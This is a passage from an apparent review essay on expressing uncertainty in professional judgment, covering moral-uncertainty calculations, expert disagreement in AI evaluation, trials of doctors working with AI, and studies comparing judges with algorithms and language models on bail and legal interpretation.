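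For views that can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting, which rescales each view's scores so that every view has the same spread. They tentatively prefer measuring the spread across only the options available in the decision at hand. With two options, each view's scores become +1 and −1, so recording gets $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$ and not recording gets −0.2. In such cases the more credible view always wins, and the size of the −20 makes no difference.

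MacAskill and colleagues accept that, under this kind of rule, when three people apply for a job, one applicant's withdrawal can change which of the other two the manager should hire. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance voting and similar methods can recommend a series of choices that is worse, on every view the person holds, than the opposite choices. Comparing the scales directly also has a problem, because extreme views can take over. If the doctor is even 1% confident that breaking confidentiality is infinitely wrong, that view outweighs all the others. If the doctor is also 1% confident that leaving a patient in danger is infinitely wrong, the calculation gives no answer.

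Despite these problems, the calculation can be useful. Suppose the doctor could also ask the patient whether she wants a note, and write one only if she agrees. This option might score +7 on the safety view, because she could refuse, and −2 on the patient-control view, because the question might put pressure on her.

| Option | Safety view (0.6) | Patient-control view (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness | With the second scale halved |
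|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record now | +10 | −20 | −2 | +2 |
| Don't record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | +7 | −2 | +3.4 | +3.8 |

Asking has the highest expected choiceworthiness on both scales, though it isn't the best option on either view. With these scores, it stays the best option unless the doctor multiplies the patient-control scale by less than a quarter or more than five. Variance voting also selects it. The doctor doesn't need to know exactly how the scales compare, and a system that let the doctor vary the scores could show which disagreements affect the decision. If the designers had fixed the scores in advance, the system would be applying their values to the doctor's patient.

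MacAskill and colleagues assume that there are moral facts to be unsure about, so the 0.6 is confidence that the safety view is true. If, as Delacroix and colleagues claim, probability is the wrong way to frame some judgments, there may be no fact that makes that confidence right or wrong.

### Seven experts out of ten

The same problem arises when a system is trained on the verdicts of several experts. If seven out of ten choose one answer, the system may report 0.7. That number could be the chance that the answer is right or only the share of experts who chose it.

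The share of experts who hold a view can differ from the probability that it is true, even on a plain matter of fact. Suppose ten radiologists judge whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, each is right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and pneumonia had a 50% chance beforehand. If seven say yes and three say no, the odds of pneumonia are $(0.7/0.3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. If the radiologists all learned the same mistaken rule, the probability could be far lower. If seven of ten teachers read Shylock's conversion as an act of mercy, 0.7 is the share who hold that reading, and there may be no further fact to estimate.

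Averaging experts' probabilities can also produce an opinion that none of them holds. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a one-in-three chance of pneumonia and the same chance of heart failure, and another gives two in three for each. Both think the diseases are unrelated. The average is 50% for each disease, so the chance of having both should be 25%, but averaging the doctors' chances of both gives about 28%. The averaged opinion therefore includes a link between the diseases that both doctors deny. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued for keeping the whole set of opinions, which also lets a reader see that the doctors disagree.

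Disagreement among experts affects how well AI systems appear to perform. When two experts disagree, a random choice between their answers will always match one of them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compare scoring to tossing a biased coin. If the reference answer is the majority's and 60% of experts support it, another expert should match it about 60% of the time. On 100 such cases, that expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If 90% of experts support each answer, the chance is 99%.

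Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. They compared the answers of three radiologists and four now-superseded AI models with the majority answer of five other radiologists. Averaged over nine findings, the three radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% of the time when they split three to two.

The models fell short of the radiologists mainly on the unanimous cases. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists matched a unanimous verdict 98% of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 each matched it 72% of the time. On the three-to-two cases, the radiologists scored 67% and the two models 60% and 62%. On a test of only disputed images, the models would have looked nearly as good as the radiologists.

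The result for enlarged hearts is more striking but less reliable, because only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed one. Gemini 3 came within 0.02 of the radiologists on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. On the unanimous images, it scored 0.35 and they scored 0.70. The researchers also reanalysed about 200,000 German mammograms. They had no independent reader for these, so they simulated one from the same verdicts that had set the reference answers. The simulated reader was therefore bound to score 100% on the unanimous cases.

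They recommend collecting several verdicts on each case and reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, at least when experts themselves score poorly. This is a good way to test whether a system can do the basic work, but it can't show who is better on the cases that divide experts, because matching a narrow majority is weak evidence of skill. A finding that an AI system "matches doctors" on disputed cases may therefore reveal very little about the skill of either. Experts can also agree and still be wrong, as when five radiologists all miss the same tumour.

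### What the model leaves out

A probability also depends on which possibilities someone chose to include. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, calls this choice the frame, and adds doubt about the frame to the usual aleatoric and epistemic kinds. Fauriat works at the French atomic energy commission and states that an AI model wrote the review's prose. Fauriat's central claim is that anything outside the frame "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear at all". For example, if a system's list of causes for headaches leaves out abuse at home, the system gives abuse no probability at all, not even a low one.

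The doctor's moral calculation had the same weakness. It included only two options, "record" and "don't record", and the total was −2 or +2 depending on the scale. No margin of error around either figure would have shown that the doctor could also ask the patient.

Fauriat treats unfamiliar cases as another failure of the frame, such as when a hospital starts admitting sicker people than those in a model's training data. Fauriat concludes that no formal method can check a frame from inside, because any wider method would have a frame of its own. The suggested remedies depend on people and new information: hostile reviews, exploration, and exercises in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and asks why.

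This is true of any single calculation, but an organisation can still measure how often its frames fail. A hospital can compare new patients with the training data and notice they are sicker. If the final diagnosis was missing from the system's list in 30 of the last 1,000 cases, 3% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will be missing in the next case, provided the cases are similar and somebody eventually found the diagnosis. A doctor could use the estimate to decide how often to look beyond the list, but not what to look for. Undetected abuse would not be among the 30, so the estimate could be too low.

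People can put a number on most professional doubts, if only by naming a price for a bet. But "70%" on a doctor's screen might be the share of similar patients who had a disease, the share of colleagues who favour one reading, or somebody's confidence in a moral view. A doctor can check whether the share of similar patients is above the threshold for treatment. The share of colleagues is a warning that others would read the case differently, and confidence in a moral view can't guide a choice until someone decides how much is at stake. Even when the doctor knows what the number means, only experiments can show whether seeing it leads to a better decision.

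## Whether doctors, AI or the two together decide better

According to the "fundamental theorem of informatics", a rule in medical computing, a person working with a computer will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a comment in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, argues that recent results contradict this. The rule does fail as a generalisation, but it holds under some conditions.

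### People, AI and the two combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than people or AI alone, whichever was better.

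The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the person alone. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One experiment produced both results with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
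| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. For example, people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling an AI that can distinguish them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since found the same pattern with generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to search for studies and extract the results, which came from 420 papers by late October 2026. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The researchers checked only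 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong.

The comparison puts the combination at a slight disadvantage, because researchers find out only afterwards whether the person or the AI was better, while a clinic has to choose in advance. Some evidence also supports dividing the work. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start, and their average result was positive but could have been due to chance. In the newer analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results than the others, though they may also have differed in other ways.

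### Three trials with doctors

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

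It's unclear why the doctors gained so little. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, whereas the doctors wrote their own prompts. Of the 50 doctors, 14 had used such a model never or only once before. Doctors may also have stuck with their first impression and dismissed good suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

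Doctors gained more from AI in a study of harder cases. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) gave 20 doctors 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them as puzzles with the confirmed diagnosis at the end. The doctors listed up to ten possible diagnoses, first unaided and then with either a search engine or a Google model trained on medical text. Their lists included the right diagnosis about 35% of the time unaided, 44% with search and 52% with the model. The model alone scored 59%, without the images and laboratory tables that the doctors had. However, a longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, and the researchers asked the model for ten diagnoses while letting doctors stop at three.

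The third trial covered management, or deciding what to do about a patient's condition. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 doctors five cases chosen because they had no clear right answers. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

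| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | What earned points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | Correct or plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and next steps |
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis | 44% (with search) | 52% | 59% | The confirmed diagnosis, anywhere on the list |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 36% | 43% | 44% | Any answer that an expert panel considered reasonable |

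Emanuel and colleagues used results of this kind to argue in *JAMA* that a doctor who supervises a better AI will make its decisions worse. But the doctors in these trials worked through the cases themselves and consulted the AI when they wanted to. Checking a finished answer is a different task, and doctors might do it better or worse. The management trial found no clear loss from including a doctor, though it had only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone and could have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

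### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiology experiment better explains how accurate advice can fail to help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw the image alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, which used only the image, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

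Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's probabilities made no difference on average. The radiologists did take the probabilities into account, which narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared several models of how the radiologists might have reasoned. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Economists call the second mistake correlation neglect.

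Suppose the odds of pneumonia are even before any evidence is considered. A radiologist thinks the X-ray favours pneumonia by two to one, but the patient's history counts against it by three to one. Together these give odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. An AI then reports that the X-ray favours pneumonia by two to one. This adds nothing, because the radiologist has already counted the X-ray. But a radiologist who treats the report as new evidence will double the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%, and wrongly conclude that the patient probably has pneumonia.

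Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists can't learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's co-authors, later joined Topol in proposing separate roles for AI and radiologists. Other researchers have also used the study's data, Collab-CXR, to design ways of dividing the work. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding, case by case, whether to ask a person and how to present the AI's prediction to them. In tests that included real answers from radiologists, it did as well as or better than the methods it was compared with.

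The AI in the radiology experiment dates from 2019. A current model could read the patient's history as well as the image. This would make it more accurate, but more of its evidence would be information the radiologist already had.

### When AI helps, harms or should replace the doctor

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of correlation neglect, and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, added the person's trust in the AI. The model treats evidence as a collection of clues about a yes-or-no question. Write $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ for how informative the person's clues and the AI's clues are, and $\lambda$ for the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person working alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau_H/2})$, where $\Phi$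 is the cumulative normal distribution. The same formula with $\tau_A$ gives the accuracy of the AI alone. A person who fully trusts the AI but overlooks the shared clues is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\tau_H+\tau_A}{\sqrt{2(\tau_H+\tau_A+2\lambda\tau_A)}}\right)$$

The term $2\lambda\tau_A$ is the penalty for counting the shared clues twice. For a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone, the formula gives results like these:

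| AI's accuracy alone | Share of AI's clues the doctor already has | Doctor with AI | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 82.6% | Doctor with AI |
| 70% | 80% | 79.5% | Doctor alone |
| 95% | 20% | 94.6% | AI alone |

A mediocre AI can therefore be useful if it supplies clues that the doctor lacks. With an overlap of 80%, the harm is small, but there is also little to gain, because even a doctor who allowed perfectly for the overlap would be right only 80.2% of the time.

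Distrust can protect people from this mistake, because someone who discounts the AI's advice also gives less weight to the shared clues. Kong and colleagues therefore argue that an organisation shouldn't always try to raise trust to the level that would suit a perfect reasoner. They also suggest training AI to supply what its users don't know, which could improve joint decisions even without making the AI more accurate.

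Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone will eventually do best. Kong and colleagues tested the extended model on data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of one of two AI models. Access to AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger AI model, would have done better alone. With the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b, people were close to adding nothing. People and AI shared too few clues to show how far people had neglected the overlap, so the test is stronger evidence that people distrust AI than that they count shared clues twice.

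### Newer models and real patients

GPT-4 and the Google model that McDuff and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and later systems do much better alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates several newer studies. In one, published in *Science* in 2026, Brodeur and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning and 89% on management, compared with 74% and 34% for doctors. Doctors scored similarly in the two trials by Goh and colleagues, where GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning and 44% on management.

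Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1 and doctors on 76 cases from a real emergency department. From the information available at triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 67% of the time, compared with 55% for doctors. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that o1-preview's lists of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of 143 puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. McDuff and colleagues' model scored 59% on a different selection of puzzles. OpenAI has long since replaced o1 too. In *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Revell (2026) reports that Microsoft announced a system in October 2026 that simulates a panel of clinicians and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

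Doctors can also gain from AI on questions with right answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested doctors on the same questions with and without a language model. Without it, they got 215 of 736 answers wrong. With it, they changed answers from wrong to right nearly five times as often as from right to wrong. But when the doctor was wrong and the model right, the doctor accepted the correction only 64% of the time. The doctors would have gained considerably more if they had recognised good advice more reliably.

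Most of these results still come from written or acted cases, in which somebody has already selected the relevant facts. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight doctors with systems including the current models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but its 150 consultations were also synthetic.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI tool that flags pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists read more than 100,000 scans of real patients with a suspected embolism. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

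Radiologists also sometimes diagnosed a clot when the AI had found none. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The radiologists may often have been wrong the first time, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots. A stable death rate suggests that the faster work did no serious harm, though it doesn't show that diagnoses became more accurate.

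*The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) reports that clinicians who could consult an AI tool made fewer errors of diagnosis and treatment in a randomised trial covering nearly 40,000 visits at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites suggests that fewer errors don't guarantee healthier patients. Clinicians in Nairobi made the final decisions, as radiologists did in the study of lung clots, so neither study can show how AI would have done alone.

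*Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, published in October 2026, tested AI on its own, using the records of consecutive patients at Sotiria General Hospital. The accuracy of four systems at identifying heart failure ranged from 69% for DeepSeek to 86.5% for ChatGPT Plus. The researchers also compared the systems' treatment recommendations with the physicians' decisions. This comparison measured agreement, so it couldn't show which plan was better when a system and a physician disagreed.

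### Difficult diagnoses and open choices

Many of the cases in these studies were difficult but not ambiguous. Each puzzle McDuff and colleagues used had a confirmed diagnosis that most doctors missed. Goh and colleagues gave partial credit for plausible alternatives in their diagnosis trial, but their graders still ranked one diagnosis as the most correct. Doing better on such cases shows that an AI is better at finding an answer when one exists, which matters a great deal to a patient whose doctor would have missed it.

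The correct answers are less clear-cut for the X-rays, because most of the findings in the radiology experiment have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues instead averaged five chest specialists' estimates and turned the average into a yes-or-no reference answer. As with the Michigan patients, this hid any disagreement. The AI's advice did harm when the AI was uncertain, and the specialists may have disagreed about some of the same images. If so, the reference answer was least reliable in the cases where the advice seemed to hurt. The main results still held when the researchers constructed the reference answer in other ways.

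Management depends more on what the patient wants. Goh and colleagues give the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the upper part of a lung, which has a high chance of being cancer. The best plan might be:

- an immediate biopsy, if the patient is unlikely to come back
- a scheduled biopsy, if the health system can arrange reliable follow-up
- a further type of scan, if the patient is reluctant to have an invasive procedure
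- repeated scans over time, if the patient doesn't have long to live

To score such cases, Goh and colleagues had five experts agree on a list of acceptable answers for each case. Doctors earned points for each reasonable answer and lost none for bad ones. A score of 43% only shows how much of the list a doctor covered, so it isn't a failing mark. GPT-4 tends to write more than doctors do, and the researchers accept that doctors who used it may have scored higher because they wrote longer answers.

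Extra suggestions cost money. Xi (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests might have caught diseases that physicians missed, but a rubric without penalties can't distinguish useful tests from wasteful ones. The NOHARM benchmark penalises both harmful advice and harmful omissions. When it was used to test 31 language models on 100 real consultations between family doctors and specialists, the models' responses had the potential to cause severe harm in up to 22% of cases.

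*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the two trials by Goh and colleagues differed in the information they provided and in their scoring, as well as in whether they tested diagnosis or management. Their different results therefore may not mean that AI helps doctors more with management than with diagnosis. Nor does the evidence support the opposite idea, that AI is good at diagnosis but weak at management. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), actors played patients over several visits. Google's system produced an appropriate plan for the first visit 95% of the time, compared with 72% for family doctors, who had to use an unfamiliar text chat. This is strong evidence that AI can draw up plans that experts approve of, but the actors weren't ill and wouldn't live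 with the results, so the study can't show whether the plans served what real patients cared about.

Some tests account for disagreement among experts when scoring answers. SCT-Bench, another benchmark described in the *Nature Medicine* comment, tests judgments about how a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. It scores each answer against the whole spread of answers from an expert panel. A model can do very well on medical multiple-choice questions and still do badly on this test. But the method rewards agreement with the panel, so it can't identify a model or doctor whose minority view is better.

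Researchers could test sensitivity to patients' aims more directly by keeping the medical facts of a case the same and changing only the patient. Doctors and AI systems could plan care for the same lung lump in someone who dreads surgery and in someone who wants certainty above all, and graders could check whether the plans changed in the right direction. This would work when the patient's wishes are clear, but not for the family doctor's note about suspected abuse, because graders would have to take a side before they could mark the decision.

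## What judges' decisions show about rules, prediction and discretion

A judge who sets bail has to predict whether the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. Deciding whether a gun in a glove compartment is "carried" involves interpretation, not prediction, and lawyers can keep disputing the answer after the ruling. Researchers have compared judges with algorithms or language models on both kinds of task. The machines usually scored higher, but the meaning of a higher score is much clearer for bail than for interpretation.

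### Predicting who will come back to court

American bail judges often see an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk and its recommendation to release or detain, and they often override the recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that such algorithms can do substantially better than a judge working alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improve on the recommendation when they override it. The study covers a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted such a tool earlier than most of the United States.

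Bail suits this kind of test because the law gives judges one aim, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. They may not, for instance, detain someone for refusing to admit guilt.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because fewer people go free. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, but cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released more of the low-risk defendants than others did. The researchers could use the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been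 if all the low-risk defendants had gone free.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

Those few judges had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker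 judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

For this task, then, a court could reduce misconduct by automating predictions, and might reduce it further by letting only the most skilled judges override them. The court would have to identify those judges from their records, since years on the bench don't predict skill. It would also have to decide how many people to detain. The study took each judge's release rate as given, and choosing that rate means weighing defendants' liberty against crimes and missed hearings.

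Judges sometimes depart from an algorithm for reasons other than a different prediction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who followed official advice is easier to forgive if the defendant commits a crime.

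### A war crimes appeal

No later event can show whether a judge interpreted a law correctly, so experimenters must build the right answer into the case. In 2016 Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal modelled on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, an army chief, had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. The legal question was whether a conviction for aiding those crimes required that his help be "specifically directed" at them.

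Some judges received a precedent that required such proof, which pointed towards reversing his conviction. The others received one that didn't, which pointed towards upholding it. The experimenters also varied the man's character. In one version he regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

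Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. When the precedent supported the conviction, the share of decisions upholding it was roughly as follows:

| Who decided | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% |
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |

Legal scholars call the model's pattern formalism, which means following the law whatever one thinks of the result. The judges' behavior was closer to legal realism, the view that judges also act on their sense of justice, politics or view of good policy, even when they mention only law in their written opinions.

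The experiment is too small to prove much about judges. Only 31 took part, spread over four versions, so a few unusual votes could change the pattern. One result fits neither theory, because more judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction when the precedent pointed towards reversal than when it supported the conviction. The precedent was also only persuasive, so the law did not oblige judges to follow it. A judge might also have treated the man's remorse as evidence about his intent. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because the trial judgment was too long for it and it worked from a summary.

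### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

A war crimes appeal is also far from a judge's ordinary work, so Posner and Saran repeated a second experiment that used a routine dispute. It came from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). A woman was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving, and her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied.

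In the story, some of them sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the place of the accident. The others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both friends lived at the time. They varied the friends' home state, the place of the accident, and which friend deserved more sympathy.

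In Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs. The judges reached it 52% of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to either. The cap seems to have mattered more to the judges, as the number of decisions that applied it suggests:

| Who decided | Law required the cap | Law did not require the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Judges under the Wyoming rule | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
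| Judges under the South Dakota standard | 6 of 23 | 9 of 25 |
| GPT-5, both states | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Overall, the judges applied the cap in 32% of the cases where the law required it and 30% of those where it didn't. They appear to have disliked limiting a badly injured woman's compensation, and the legal test made little difference to their decisions. The Wyoming rule may have restrained them more than the South Dakota standard, but only 13 judges worked under it.

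The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were the most formalistic, following the law every time. Two older models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, did so only half the time. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state in every case, including those in Wyoming, where that was always wrong. GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of its runs, and a third of the wrong rulings that Posner and Saran examined cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska.

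### Errors and judgments

The scores of 100% and 52% count every departure from the expected answer as an error, but the judges' written reasons show that the 29 departures were of different kinds. Twenty-six came under the South Dakota standard, and in 14 of those the judge reasoned that the friends lived in different states. They did by the time of the trial, because the driver had moved, but the test depends on where they lived when the accident happened. Using the wrong date is a mistake on any theory of law, and the wronged party would want it caught.

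In two of the three departures under the Wyoming rule, the judges deliberately avoided the cap by invoking a "public policy exception". Other judges weighed the factors in South Dakota's standard differently from the experimenters. These factors include where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been there, and called the shared home state trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran doubt that this was wrong, because they think the standard allows it. But in the same opinion, the judge suggested that the driver had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, which contradicts the case file.

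This is why the two researchers don't conclude that AI is the better judge. GPT-5 was better if the judges who avoided the cap were confused. But those judges may have been using the discretion that the standard gave them to compensate an injured woman fully, in which case GPT-5 may have missed the standard's purpose. A later ruling gives the judges' instinct some support. They took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps.

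But the judges' behaviour also gives formalists a good argument. None of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly avoided the cap mentioned it in their reasons. A party can't appeal against a motive that the judge doesn't disclose, and people who want to know their rights in advance can't plan around it. Spamann and Klerman's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* notes, in a summary of the experiment, that critics of open standards have long predicted that they let judges decide in biased ways. Even the mistake about dates may not have been entirely innocent. Of the 23 South Dakota judges who should have applied the cap, 9 avoided it and gave this mistake among their reasons. Of the 25 who should not have applied it, only 5 made the same mistake and applied it. These numbers are too small to settle whether the mistake was innocent.

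Posner is also cautious because law students, like GPT, follow rules more strictly than judges do. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes a stronger claim from an early draft of the war crimes paper, that GPT must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than they are. That conclusion is premature, because experience on the bench could teach judges when a rule produces injustice, or it could teach them that they can get away with ignoring one. Among the bail judges, more experience wasn't associated with better decisions.

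In the lecture, Posner also objected that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The judges who never mentioned the cap have the same problem, and Posner thinks it affects models too, because they learn from the "official story" that judges tell about their work. His other objection concerns institutions. Judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure, and Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept being judged by a machine they couldn't influence through appointments. In a case that could go either way, Posner would want a person to "flip the coin so we can argue about it", without suggesting that a person would decide more accurately.

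Judges need different help with the two kinds of departure. A system that reads a draft ruling could point out that the date of the accident is the one that counts, and leave the judge to decide how much the shared home state matters. This might have prevented up to 14 of the departures without taking any judgment away from the judges. The system could also prompt a judge who has avoided the cap to explain why. Posner and Saran tested models only as replacements for judges, so it is unknown how judges would respond to such a check.

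### Law or justice on request

One could try to instruct a model to take account of justice. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide the war crimes case as the judges had, and failed. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir tested the idea on a much larger scale. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The cases involved a conflict between a legal rule and what seemed just in the circumstances.

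People balanced the law and justice, but the models mostly didn't. They largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents hardly changed this. Asking a model to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made it somewhat less rigid, but it was still far more rigid than people.

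If a court used such a model, whoever wrote its instructions would be making much of the decision. A ministry that chose "follow the law" would have settled thousands of conflicts between rules and fairness before anyone had heard the facts. That could be an advantage, because the public can see a ministry's instruction but not a judge's private feeling about damages caps. However, the court would also give up adjusting to the single case, which is the reason for having a standard. The models varied much less than people did, and Katz and Zamir generally count that as a virtue because professionals differ so much on the same case. They add that consistency has drawbacks too. If all judges share one mistaken reading, a higher court has no dissenting ruling to prefer.

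These models are no longer the newest, and a later one might balance the two considerations better. But in the car accident case, GPT-5 followed the rules more strictly than GPT-4o did.

### Answers that change with the wording

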